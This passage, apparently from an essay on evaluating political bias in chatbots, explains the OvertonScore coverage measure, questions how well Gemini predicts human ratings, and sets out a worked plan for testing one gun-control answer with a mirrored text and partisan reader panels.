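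The OvertonScore asks people whether an answer includes their own view. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, named it after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable. Their 1,208 American participants wrote down their views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes. An answer covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5:

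Coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two, support for stricter laws and a mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who held it. The same answer would then score about 0.66, because 61% supported stricter laws and 5% held the mixed position.

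The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 without weighting. Even the best answers from all eight combined covered only 69% of the viewpoints. Measuring coverage is a useful check on any test that recognizes only two sides, but it still depends on readers. Someone who wants her side to win may say that an answer barely represents her view when it gives that view a full paragraph.

Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted in the ratings by Westwood and colleagues (r = −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be chance. But the two measures can conflict in principle, since a bland answer may seem neutral while leaving out almost everyone's view.

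Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the human ratings on 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's predictions alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26, calculated from their published scores. Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it second to last. The models' scores were close together, so small errors could change the order, but a developer who relied on the predictions could still choose the wrong model.

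### A plan for testing one answer

Suppose a company wants to test its chatbot's answer to the question "Should the state pass this gun-control law?" The tester assesses the text first. She asks several campaigners on each side for their strongest arguments and evidence, and fact-checkers verify them. Human graders and models from two different companies then record which of these points the answer includes, how accurately it states them and how much space it gives each side. This method tests the choice of evidence, which using a mirrored text can't do.

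Next, she writes a mirrored version that swaps the order, length and tone of the two sides' arguments. She recruits 400 supporters of the law, 400 opponents and 200 people without a side, grouped by the positions they gave in a survey several weeks earlier. Half of each group reads the original and half reads the mirror, with no company named. With the text in front of them, people first mark any sentence they find unfair and name any missing argument. They then rate the text's slant and say whether they approve of it. Finally, they rate ten other texts, including a press release from each side, so that she can adjust for harsh raters and see how people use the scale.

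Suppose the average slant ratings are:

| Group | Original | Mirror | Estimated slant | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +1.4 | +1.3 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Supporters | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The midpoint of the original's ratings is +0.4, so an ordinary test would show the answer leaning toward the law. Comparing the answer with its mirror gives a slant in presentation of only 0.05. If ratings vary as much as they did in the UPS strike study, each group's estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so a slant of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The apparent lean comes from the opponents' larger shift.

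Other results would call for different responses:

| Check of the text | Slant from the mirrored versions | Approval | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' best points included | Near zero | High and equal | The answer treats the sides evenly, and both accept it |
| Both sides' best points included | Near zero | Much lower on one side | That side is more suspicious or has a different standard of fairness |
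| Both sides' best points included | Near zero | Low on both sides | Both sides see hostility, or the answer is badly written |
| One side's best evidence missing | Near zero | High and equal | Readers missed the omission or didn't mind it |
| Both sides' best points included | Clearly above or below zero | Any | The order, length or tone favors one side |
| Any | The groups' estimates disagree | Any | A shift changed between versions, so the estimates are unreliable |

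The sentences that readers marked as unfair help with the doubtful cases. If approval is low on both sides and people without a side also call the answer confusing, the writing is probably the problem. If only partisans object, and they mark the same sentences as unfair for opposite reasons, hostile perception is the more likely cause. If approval is low only among opponents of the law, and many of them name the same missing argument, the tester should check whether her campaigners overlooked it before attributing the low approval to reader bias.

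The full procedure is too much work to repeat for every answer a chatbot might give. A company could instead run it on a few dozen answers and compare the results with its grader models' scores. It would then know how often the graders are wrong, and on which subjects, before using them on thousands of other answers.
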